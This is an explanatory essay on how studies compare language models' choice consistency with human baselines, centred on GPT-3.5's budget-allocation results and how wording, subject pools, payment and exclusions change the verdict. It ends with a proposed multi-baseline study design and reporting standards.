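The researchers told GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions it liked most. In each round, it divided 100 points between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. For example, each point might return $0.80 in Asset A and $0.20 in Asset B. The researchers collected 100 runs of 25 rounds, with random returns and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, set to 0. They repeated the test with points divided between money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes.

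In July 2023, the researchers gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample, recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats. The paper's sample sizes imply that 115 people saw the original format, and the human averages below come from that group.

| Choices about | GPT's average CCEI | People's average CCEI | GPT runs with no violation | People with no violation |
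|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95% | 61% |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89% | 79% |
| Sharing money | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81% | 52% |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92% | 43% |

GPT's lead was statistically significant in all four domains.

### How the people were paid

Everyone received $6 for taking part, and one person in 30 won a bonus. The researchers picked one of each winner's 100 decisions and carried it out, unless it was about food, in which case the winner got a fixed $50. The choices about risk, time and sharing were therefore incentivized, while those about food were hypothetical. Food had the lowest human average, but sharing money was almost as low, and the domains differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to payment.

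The incentives were very small. Each decision had a 1 in 3,000 chance of counting for payment, and none could pay more than $100, so a decision was worth at most about 3 cents on average. These are even weaker incentives than the one-in-ten scheme that Brañas-Garza and colleagues advise against.

Participants also had to answer comprehension questions, and the instructions warned that mistakes might end their participation. If this removed confused participants, it would have raised the human average.

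### A change of wording reverses the result

One of the other two formats stated prices in points per dollar instead of dollars per point. Participants read that 1.25 points returned $1, rather than that 1 point returned $0.80, but the available choices were the same. The remaining format listed 11 options on the budget line and asked for the best one. The table shows averages across the four domains. The human figures for the two new formats come from the paper's regression estimates.

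| Format | GPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.998 | 0.974 |
| Prices turned around | 0.844 | about 0.947 |
| List of 11 options | 0.851 | about 0.965 |

GPT's consistency score was 0.024 higher than people's in the original format, but about 0.10 lower with the prices turned around and 0.11 lower with the list. If the researchers had started with either of those formats, they would have concluded that people choose more consistently than GPT. When GPT shared money with the prices turned around, it averaged 0.698, which is below the average of about 0.72 for random choosers on the study's budgets. The figure for random choosers is implied by the paper's comparison of each score with random choice.

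GPT's answers in the original format look a lot like the output of a simple rule, which is to divide the points in proportion to the two returns in the prompt. With returns of 0.8 and 0.2, the rule puts 80 points in one asset and 20 in the other. If x and y are the payoffs from the two assets, this is also the choice that maximizes

U = √x + √y

so a chooser who followed the rule would score a perfect 1 without weighing up anything. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions in which this rule corresponds to a curvature of 0.5 and equal weights on the two goods. GPT's estimated curvature was 0.488 for risk, 0.466 for time, 0.520 for sharing and 0.491 for food, and all four weights were within 0.012 of one half. It would be a strange coincidence if GPT had almost the same tastes in gambling, waiting, generosity and tomatoes. People's estimates ranged from 0.330 to 0.981.

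The same rule might explain part of what went wrong when the prices were stated the other way around. The prompt would then contain the numbers 1.25 and 5, and dividing the points in that proportion gives 20 and 80, which return $16 each. In this format, the rule buys equal amounts of both goods at any price. GPT's choices about risk and time did almost stop responding to price. But buying equal amounts every time would still score a perfect 1, so GPT must have been erratic as well. The researchers instead guess that GPT falls back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the wording is unfamiliar.

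### One model score, three human baselines

Instead of recruiting participants, the researchers could have taken their human baseline from an earlier study of risky choices. The table compares GPT's score of 0.998 with the scores of the US sample and the Berkeley and Dutch groups.

| | US sample | Berkeley | Dutch panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CCEI on risk | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.881 |
| GPT's lead | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
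| Risk decisions per person | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| How people answered | Gave two numbers | Clicked on a line | Clicked on a line |
| Setting | Online | Laboratory | Online |
| Who could earn money from their choices | 1 person in 30 | Everyone | Everyone |
| Most a decision could be worth on average | 3 cents | $1 | €1 |
| Random choosers' average | about 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

GPT's lead over the Dutch panel is more than six times its lead over the US sample. This could be because Americans on Prolific choose far more consistently than Dutch adults, but the rest of the table gives several other possible reasons.

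The Berkeley group made more decisions, which could explain some of its deficit, since more decisions give people more chances to contradict themselves. This can't explain the Dutch deficit, because the Dutch and US participants made the same number of choices about risk. About half of the Berkeley group also faced accounts with unequal odds, according to Choi and colleagues, whereas the odds were always equal in the other two studies.

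The interface may matter more, because the US format may have made it easier to follow a rule exactly. A US participant who answered "50 and 50" in every round, without reading the returns, would have scored a perfect 1, because spending the same amount on each asset maximizes a logarithmic utility function. Doing this on the Berkeley screen meant finding the exact middle of a new line each time, starting from a random position. Only one participant in the equal-odds sessions came close.

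Payment probably doesn't explain the differences, because the group with the smallest incentives scored highest. Random choices would score somewhat higher on the US task, but adjusting for this doesn't change the order. The US sample was about 93 percent of the way from random choice to perfect consistency, the Berkeley group nearly 90 percent and the Dutch panel 65 percent.

The US and Dutch averages are 0.099 apart. Differences in who took part probably account for some of that gap, though scores differed fairly little between demographic groups within the US sample. With other characteristics held constant, people over 54 scored about 0.009 lower than those in the middle age group, and education made no significant difference. The largest difference was 0.031, between white participants and everyone else.

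Chen and colleagues also compared GPT with the averages from earlier studies of people, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.918. GPT's lead over that mean on risk is 0.080. All of these leads are correct, but a headline claim that GPT "outperforms humans" could refer to any of them.

### New models, same people

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. They recruited no new people for these tasks and compared the models with the 2023 participants who had seen the original format. On the risk task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average consistency scores of 1.000, while two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.980 and 0.953.

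Wang and colleagues report that Llama performed worse than humans on risk, which is true of the US sample. Llama would have tied with the Berkeley group and beaten the Dutch panel by 0.072. Wang and colleagues list human averages from 0.881 to 0.980 for comparable risk tasks, and the people they chose are at the very top of that range, which makes the comparison harder for the models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 would still win against any of those baselines, but whether Llama does worse than humans depends on which baseline is used.

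The instructions also differed. The people in 2023 were told to choose what they liked most, whereas the models were told to maximize their payoff. The models were also given a worked example, and each prompt included their own earlier answers. The instruction to maximize made little difference to GPT-4o. Its score on risk fell by only 0.004 when the researchers restored the 2023 wording and removed the payment rule.

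Other changes mattered much more for the small models. Qwen's score on risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739 when all 25 decisions came in one prompt, and Llama's fell from 0.953 to 0.841. Qwen also became less consistent as the stated stakes rose:

| Stated stakes | Qwen's average CCEI on risk |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.980 |
| 10 times | 0.932 |
| 100 times | 0.899 |
| 1,000 times | 0.802 |

Qwen matched the US sample at the original stakes but fell well below the Dutch panel at the highest stakes, although no money was at stake in either case. The 2023 participants faced only one level of stakes, so their data can't show whether people would also have changed at higher stakes.

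Giving the models a list of options had badly hurt GPT-3.5's scores, but it lowered those of the larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, only slightly. The study didn't test the format with the prices reversed.

### Tests against rules instead of people

Several papers from 2026 measure AI systems against the rules of consistent choice, so they need no human baseline. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes generating many budget problems, checking a model's answers against GARP, and perhaps training the model to reduce its violations. The 2023 test used only two goods and relatively few budgets. A model can answer thousands of harder problems, and the check requires no answer key because it only tests whether the model's choices contradict each other.

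In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models menus of investments that differed in average return and risk. They tested the models' choices against six rules, such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applied a similar test to moral dilemmas. A single ranking of moral principles could explain the model's usual choices in 36 of 60 sets, but the model followed its ranking at least nine times out of ten in only eight sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking.

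These tests avoid choosing a human baseline, so they can't show that AI systems are more consistent than people. A model whose choices fit a single ranking in 60 percent of cases could be more or less consistent than people doing the same task. Using a human score from a budget experiment wouldn't help, because consistency on one task is a poor guide to consistency on another.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared risky choices by reasoning and conversational models with those of participants recruited on Prolific. When the gambles were explicit, a standard model of risky choice fitted GPT-5.1's answers almost perfectly (correlation 1.00) but the human answers only moderately (0.67). If the model used one set of preferences for all the human participants, part of this gap would reflect disagreement between people, each of whom might have been consistent.

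*GARP-EFM* (2026) trains an AI system on the choices of artificial consumers who maximize utility, then tests its predictions on older human data. The data cover 154 people who each faced 50 budgets, and the system predicts each person's last 15 choices from the first 35. Only 20 people satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI across all 154 was 0.870. The paper doesn't use this average to judge whether AI is more consistent than people, but if it were used that way, GPT-3.5's lead would be even larger than it is over the Dutch panel.

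### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

The significance tests in the 2023 study treat both the 100 GPT runs and the 115 people as samples of individuals. The people were a sample of US adults, so their average is evidence about other US adults. The runs all came from GPT-3.5-Turbo with one set of instructions, so for a claim about AI in general, the sample size was one. More runs would give a more precise score for that model on this task, but they wouldn't show how other AI systems behave.

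In a check that shows the difference, Chen and colleagues built 10,000 artificial choosers, each from 25 choices drawn at random from the real ones. Each artificial chooser therefore combined choices from many runs or many people.

| Choices about risk | Violate GARP |
|---|---|
| One GPT run | 5% |
| Patchwork of GPT runs | 7.9% |
| One person | 39% |
| Patchwork of people | 95.4% |

Combining choices from different GPT runs made almost no difference to consistency, because every run chose in nearly the same way. People's preferences varied much more, so combining choices from different people almost guaranteed a contradiction. On the sharing task, the weight placed on one's own payment had a standard deviation of 0.203 among people and 0.019 across GPT runs.

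Giving the model different identities didn't create this variety. GPT's scores barely changed when the researchers told it to act as a young child, an elderly person or someone with an elementary school education. Wang and colleagues found the same with their four models, including when they assigned occupations.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the theory behind GARP applies to a single chooser facing a series of budgets. Researchers can reasonably score a GPT run and a person the same way, since each produces one series of choices. But the survey notes that results change with the prompt, the model and its version. To learn how much AI systems vary, researchers need to sample different prompts, models and versions instead of repeating the same prompt.

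Missing answers can also make the runs look more consistent than they are. The 2023 researchers left out rounds in which GPT refused to answer or gave an invalid response, which happened in 9.8 percent of cases at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature didn't significantly change GPT's consistency, but that result covers only the valid answers.

### Scores near the ceiling

On risk, 61 percent of the US sample scored a perfect 1, above GPT's average of 0.998. GPT's lead comes from the other 39 percent, who averaged about 0.95. Even in the Dutch panel, where GPT's lead is largest, Choi and colleagues found that 22.8 percent of participants made no violations. Silverman (2015), who coauthored the Dutch study, gives a 75th percentile of 0.998 in conference slides, so about a quarter of the panel did at least as well as GPT's average.

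Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test to see whether the models' scores could pass for human ones. They repeatedly drew one model score and one human score and checked which was more likely in the human data. All four models passed. GPT-4o could hardly fail on risk, because it averaged 1.000 and a perfect score is the most common human result. The same scores therefore showed GPT-4o to be both more consistent than people and indistinguishable from them.

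When two systems both score 1, the CCEI can't show which is more consistent or how either one chooses. GPT-3.5 would score 1 by dividing the points in proportion to the returns, and so would a newer model that calculated expected values and put everything in the better asset. The index can also equal 1 when GARP fails, because if a person's chosen bundle costs exactly as much as another one, lowering e by any amount removes the comparison. Andrews shows that this almost never happens when prices are drawn randomly, provided each choice depends only on its own budget and uses all of it.

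Models that do almost perfectly on basic consistency tests can still be inconsistent on others. The models Buchanan and Foster tested scored at or near the maximum for transitivity. But moving an investment to a different place on the menu, or adding a third investment that was worse in every respect, could change how much a model favored an option. These changes mostly affected choices between options the model valued about equally.

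## Which human condition is the fair comparison

The size of GPT-3.5's lead over people on choices about risk depended on which study supplied the people. None of those groups is the right human baseline for every purpose, and a baseline that suits one question can mislead on another. Researchers need different participants to test whether people and AI choose differently when treated alike, whether AI has passed the best that people can do, whether it could take over a particular job, and how it compares with the public.

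### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should borrow a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is what someone does on a particular test. Babies, for example, seem to know that things fall, because they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor motor control makes them drop their toys anyway, which hides this knowledge.

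A person who has stable preferences but skims a lottery list may switch back and forth, which is a failure of performance. Someone with no stable preferences can't fix the problem by reading more carefully. Language models have performance problems too, for example when a response length limit cuts off their reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a model that fails a task can pass it just by writing a longer chain of reasoning.

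Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make an image-recognition system mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of such systems, fooling them took changes that made the cat look like a dog to people too.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some systems label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until one learns that they must pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from such labels agreed with the systems more often than chance would predict.
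- Adapt the task to each side. Psychologists who study rewards give rodents water, children stickers and adults money. Giving all of them dollars would make the conditions identical and the comparison useless.

The advice about rewards applies to payment. Belotti and colleagues offered language models money, a human incentive, without any evidence that it motivates such models. Raising the models' reasoning limit may be closer to paying people, since it at least allows more effort.

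The distinction could be used to excuse any failure, because there is always another obstacle to blame. Firestone proposes removing the plausible obstacles and checking whether the difference remains. In one study, image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same. The answers were simple and the images didn't favor people in any obvious way. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still performed close to chance after a million.

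A comparison can also score machines against an inflated idea of human ability, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. For example, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7 percent of the time. A model that gave every official answer would therefore have received a perfect score for human-likeness, even though it disagreed with people nearly a third of the time.

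### Standards for human baselines

Unequal preparation can reverse a result. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Wang and colleagues' study of budget choices had the opposite mismatch, because only the models were told to maximize their payoff.

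In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines in AI evaluations. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found widespread problems, including small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results with no measure of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, cites the review when discussing claims that a model scored "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were.

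The most detailed recent proposal comes from Google DeepMind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples (if any), response format and tools. These rules are a good starting point, but they don't settle whom to test or what to pay them.

### The same procedure for both

To find out whether a model and people choose differently under the same procedure, researchers should compare the model with people who read the same text and receive a flat fee or nothing. In both cases, the choices don't affect what the chooser receives, so payment can't explain a difference. The number of decisions and the way of answering should also match.

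Studies often match some of these things but not others. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), the tasks for people and models followed the same logic, but people used graphical screens and models received structured text. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) came closer by giving 75 models and 376 American adults the same 12 items to rate. The instructions differed mainly in addressing the models "as an AI model" and the adults "as an AI user".

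The same text may still be a different task for a person and a model. Typing two numbers that add up to 100 is easy for most adults but may be hard for a small model. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports that incidental demands like this lowered scores, especially for models with fewer parameters or less training. This might explain why the small Qwen model became much less consistent when all 25 decisions came in one prompt. People also have incidental problems, such as boredom.

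It is best to compare people and models in several formats and see whether the result holds. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that researchers must establish measurement invariance before they compare average scores. Roughly, this means that a person and a model with the same underlying trait should get the same score. GPT-3.5's results on budget choices give no reason to assume this, since it did better than people in one format but worse when the prices were turned around. Lin cites an even larger swing, in which GPT-4's accuracy on a false-belief puzzle fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object was on a box instead of in it. If the ranking changes with the format, a study should report each format separately and not name an overall winner.

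### People at their best

A claim that AI has surpassed human ability needs a stronger baseline of people who want to do well, have practised, and have plenty of time and a calculator. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like saying that someone became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If the system can write thousands of words of reasoning or run code, people who split 25 budgets in their heads are not a fair measure of human ability.

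*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting the tasks. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit, and the best attempt became the baseline.

Taking the best attempt makes the baseline depend on how many people try. If participants are a random sample, the best of n will on average fall at the n/(n + 1) point of the distribution, which is the 67th percentile for two people and the 91st for ten. The problem is worse for consistency scores because many people get the maximum score. In the Dutch panel, 22.8 percent of participants made no violations, so the best of ten would have a perfect score, which no AI system could beat, 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.772¹⁰). The average score of well-prepared people is a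 more useful baseline, unless the AI system gets the same number of attempts.

People at their best would also check their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, offered people six standard rules of choice along with deliberately absurd opposites, which people endorsed only about 10 percent of the time. When people broke a standard rule they had endorsed, they gave up the rule in 13 percent of cases and changed their choices in 47 percent, so letting people revise would remove nearly half of those violations.

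But some people break the rules on purpose, and for them a revised score isn't an improvement. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, offered people this choice:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 percent chance of €30, but A has a 42 percent chance of €9 and B only 38 percent, so A is better. Yet anyone who picks A has a one-in-five chance of getting nothing and learning that B would have paid €30. In a 1992 experiment with the same lotteries at lower stakes, 42 percent of 90 people picked B, perhaps to avoid regret.

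Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd rules, because including them could have made the standard ones look better by comparison, and gave everyone a chance to revise. About 70 percent of the violations they could clearly interpret were intentional. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalyzed the 2022 data, ran a new experiment with 451 people, and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity, the rule closest to GARP, but the evidence on it conflicts. In Herweg and colleagues' experiment, which used lotteries likely to provoke regret, intentional violations of transitivity outnumbered mistaken ones.

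This baseline is about people's ability to choose consistently, not whether they normally want to, so researchers can avoid the dispute by asking both people and models to make choices that don't contradict one another. But anyone with a calculator could then score a perfect CCEI of 1 on a budget task by spending the same amount on each asset every time. An AI system could tie with these people but not beat them, so a high CCEI can't support the claim that AI has exceeded human ability.

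### People who now do the job

When an employer is deciding whether to replace someone with an AI system, the right baseline is the people who now do that job, at its real stakes. Even skilled outsiders can be a misleading baseline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organization METR, includes a small test on five real problems in a software project. Outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers to solve them.

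*The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT with doctors who answered medical questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22 percent of the doctors'. This result is useful to someone choosing between ChatGPT and Reddit, but it is much weaker evidence about whether ChatGPT could replace a doctor who is treating a patient.

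Consistency is hard to measure at work because the same case rarely comes up twice. A loan officer who approves one applicant and rejects a similar one may have noticed a real difference between them. An employer could tell staff that some cases will be repeated, then disguise a few old ones and add them to the normal workload. Grimstad and Jørgensen did something similar with their repeated programming tasks. Staff wouldn't know which cases were repeats, so they would have their usual reasons to take care. The AI system could then be given the same cases.

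One AI system may also replace many people. Disagreement between two surgeons doesn't measure either one's choice consistency, but it matters to a patient who might see either of them. A hospital that plans to replace a department's judgments with one system's should therefore measure how much its surgeons disagree with each other, as well as each surgeon's consistency.

A system can also be more consistent than the staff by making the same mistake every time. Burnell and colleagues do not consider tests of general ability a substitute for testing a system on the work it will do. Tests on that work need to measure the quality of decisions as well as their consistency.

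### People in general

Claims about people in general need a representative sample with few exclusions, and published experiments are usually a poor source of one. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes a benchmark built from published studies, whose participants were mainly university students in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. The only non-student sample came from a public park in the United States.

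Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The restriction makes sense for measuring abilities that depend on schooling, but it would probably raise the baseline for choice consistency, because people with low education scored below average in the Dutch panel.

Romero and colleagues want to compare AI with the whole world's population. They give a language model the results of a known group on a test question and ask it to predict how everyone else would do. Their best methods had low errors when checked against real subgroups. But the questions all had right answers, so this doesn't show that a language model can predict how consistently people choose. It would also be odd to let an AI system estimate the human score that AI is compared with.

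Exclusions can be large even in ordinary online studies. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recruited 275 people and dropped 83 (30 percent) for failing screening or attention checks. The expected loss was about a third. Excluding them may be sensible in a study of how people use AI advice, but the remaining participants are no longer a fair sample of how carefully people choose.

One argument for excluding more people is that a model deserves little credit for beating someone who didn't read the question. But people also make real decisions without reading carefully, and a baseline for the public should include them. Reporting percentiles, as Burnell and colleagues suggest, limits how much careless participants distort the comparison. If a tenth of the sample is careless, a model that outscores all of them and half of the attentive participants outscores 55 percent of the full sample,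 compared with 50 percent when the careless participants are excluded.

Using percentiles instead of averages can also change whether the model or the human sample appears to do better. On risky choices, GPT-3.5's average score was higher than the US sample's average, but it was higher than the individual scores of at most 39 percent of the people in that sample.

### A study with several human baselines

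One study could cover most of these questions by giving the same decisions to several groups of people and several models. The main conditions would be:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Small sums, hypothetical | Flat fee | The prompt describes the sums as hypothetical |
| Small sums, real | One decision paid out | The prompt promises to pay one decision to a person, and the researchers do so |
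| Large sums, hypothetical | Flat fee | The prompt describes the sums as hypothetical |
| Also varied | Students, a national panel, professional investors | Short and long reasoning |

Comparing real with hypothetical choices over small sums shows the effect of payment, and comparing small with large hypothetical sums shows the effect of size. Testing large real sums would cost too much in most countries. Paying out the model's choice makes the promise of payment true, although the model can't verify it. Every model prompt should name the same recipient, because models sometimes choose differently for themselves than for other people.

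Varying the length of reasoning is worthwhile because earlier results on reasoning disagree. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models followed the basic rules of rational choice more often when they reasoned before answering. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found that reasoning did not reliably make models less sensitive to context. For example, models chose the more expensive of two products 36 percent more often when paying with a gift card than when paying from a checking account, even though they could keep the unspent money either way. Reasoning may help a model apply a rule within one question but not stop the wording from changing which rule it applies.

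Each participant would make 25 budget decisions, with the prices reversed for half of the participants. They would also make 15 choices between a gamble and a sure amount, each shown four times, twice in each of two equivalent wordings. Sun and colleagues showed every question with the options in both orders, and this study should vary the order too.

The repeated choices make it possible to separate noise from the effect of wording. Suppose someone takes a gamble with probability p in one wording and q in the other, and answers independently each time. On average, they change their answer to the same wording at a rate of

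p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

and across the two wordings at a rate of

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Suppose a person chooses an option with probability p under one wording of a question and q under another. They change their answer more often when the wording changes than when it stays the same, by (p − q)², which is zero when wording has no effect. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, they change their answer 40 percent of the time when the wording stays the same and 44 percent when it changes, so nearly all of their inconsistency is noise. Now take a model that always repeats its answer to the same wording but gives opposite answers to the two wordings on three of the 15 questions. Its rates are zero and 20 percent, so it changes its answer less often than the person does but is more affected by wording.

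People and models differ in their access to earlier answers, which could spoil this calculation. A person partly remembers their earlier answers. A model has access to all of them if the questions come in one conversation, and to none if each question starts a new one. Neither setup matches the human condition, so the researchers should run both.

With 200 people in each combination of pay and subject pool, the study would need 1,800 participants. If consistency scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, the margin of error on the difference between two of these groups is about 0.027, roughly the size of the Dutch education gap. Combining the subject pools gives 600 people in each pay condition and cuts the margin to 0.016. Testing whether payment affects students differently from the national panel requires comparing four groups, which raises the margin to 0.039, so the study could miss a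 modest difference of that kind.

Extra runs of the same model don't add to the sample in this way. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that running a model is so cheap that researchers can try many prompts and settings, which makes chance findings more likely. Lin recommends that researchers register the design and stopping rule, and decide what counts as one observation, before they start.

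### Invalid answers and refusals

Human participants skip questions and quit, and models refuse or give answers that don't fit the format. A study should apply the same rules to both when handling these problems. If its website lets a person correct two numbers that don't add up to 100, the model should also get one more chance. If the study excludes people who fail a comprehension question, it should also exclude model runs that fail it.

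Dropping incomplete answers can hide a lot of inconsistency. Suppose a model is given 1,000 pairs of repeated questions. In 100 pairs, it gives no usable answer to at least one of the two questions. It changes its answer in 45 of the other 900, or 5 percent. The rate across all 1,000 pairs could be from 4.5 to 14.5 percent, depending on what the model would have done in the missing pairs. If people change their answers 10 percent of the time, these results don't show whether people or the model are more consistent.

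Refusals can be inconsistent too, as when Claude Opus 5.5's refusals depended on the order of the options. The researchers should therefore run the analysis twice, scoring refusals once as missing and once as a third possible answer. On the budget task, leaving out a model's invalid rounds can raise its CCEI but never lower it, so they should remove the same rounds from a randomly chosen person's data before comparing the two scores.

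Different analyses in one study sometimes need different exclusion rules. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) included 172 of the 185 people who completed a game of rock-paper-scissors when analyzing their behavior, and 184 when fitting models to it. A consistency study should report its main result with and without exclusions, for both people and AI.

### What different results would show

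| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The model beats every human group in every format | It is more consistent than these people on this task, and pay or sample can't explain why |
| The model beats the national panel but not the students | It is more consistent than the average adult, but not than students |
| The gap disappears when people receive the outcome of a choice | People could match the model but had too little reason to try |
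| Large sums make people more cautious but no more or less consistent | The size of the sums affects preferences, so comparisons of risk-taking must match it |
| The model's lead disappears with short reasoning | The lead depends on a setting, which any claim should mention |
| Stated stakes change the model's consistency | The description affects its choices, whether or not it cares about the outcome |
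| The model changes fewer answers on repeats but more across wordings | It has less noise but is more sensitive to wording |

If payment makes no significant difference to people, the researchers still need an equivalence test before concluding that it doesn't matter. They also can't assume that large real sums would have the same effect as large imaginary ones, although in Nairobi the results with large imaginary sums were closer to those with large real sums than the results with small payments were.

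People and models with equal scores could have different weaknesses, so it also matters which questions they get wrong. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) recommends giving people and models the same items to see whether they are inconsistent on the same comparisons. If the inconsistencies overlap, the questions may be confusing, the options may be almost equally good, or the model may have learned a human bias from human writing. If they don't overlap, a person checking the model's answers has a better chance of catching its mistakes.

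### When only one human group is affordable

Most researchers can't recruit 1,800 people. If they can run only one human condition for a general comparison, a representative sample paid a flat fee is probably the best choice. Ordinary payment has had little detectable effect on multiple switching, whereas differences between subject pools can be large, so a better sample is likely to help more than bonuses. The claim should then name the group, for example "more consistent than 300 American adults who received a flat fee".

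Researchers who can only recruit a convenience sample should pick a group that makes their claim harder to support. Students tend to choose more consistently than other adults, so a model that is more consistent than students is probably also more consistent than a representative sample. A model that is less consistent than students might still be more consistent than the public, so researchers who want to show that a model is less consistent than people would do better to compare it with a group that usually scores low.

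They can also work out how wrong the baseline would have to be to change the conclusion. If a model scores 0.96 and unpaid people average 0.88, payment would have to raise the human average by 0.08 to match the model, which is about three times the Dutch education gap. If the model's lead is only 0.01, almost any change of sample or format could reverse it.

Readers need enough detail to make that judgment themselves. At a minimum, a study should report:

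- how many people took part, how the researchers found them and what they earned
- the instructions, practice, time and tools on each side
- the full distribution of scores, along with the score for random choice on the same questions
- how many people and model runs the researchers excluded, and how those scored
- every known difference between the human and AI procedures

STREAM requires a model report to include the details of an evaluation, even if the paper that introduced the benchmark already gives them. It also calls for developers to say whether they decided how to interpret the scores before or after running the test. It would also help if researchers said when they chose the human baseline, because someone who chooses it after seeing the model's score can often find one that the model beats.
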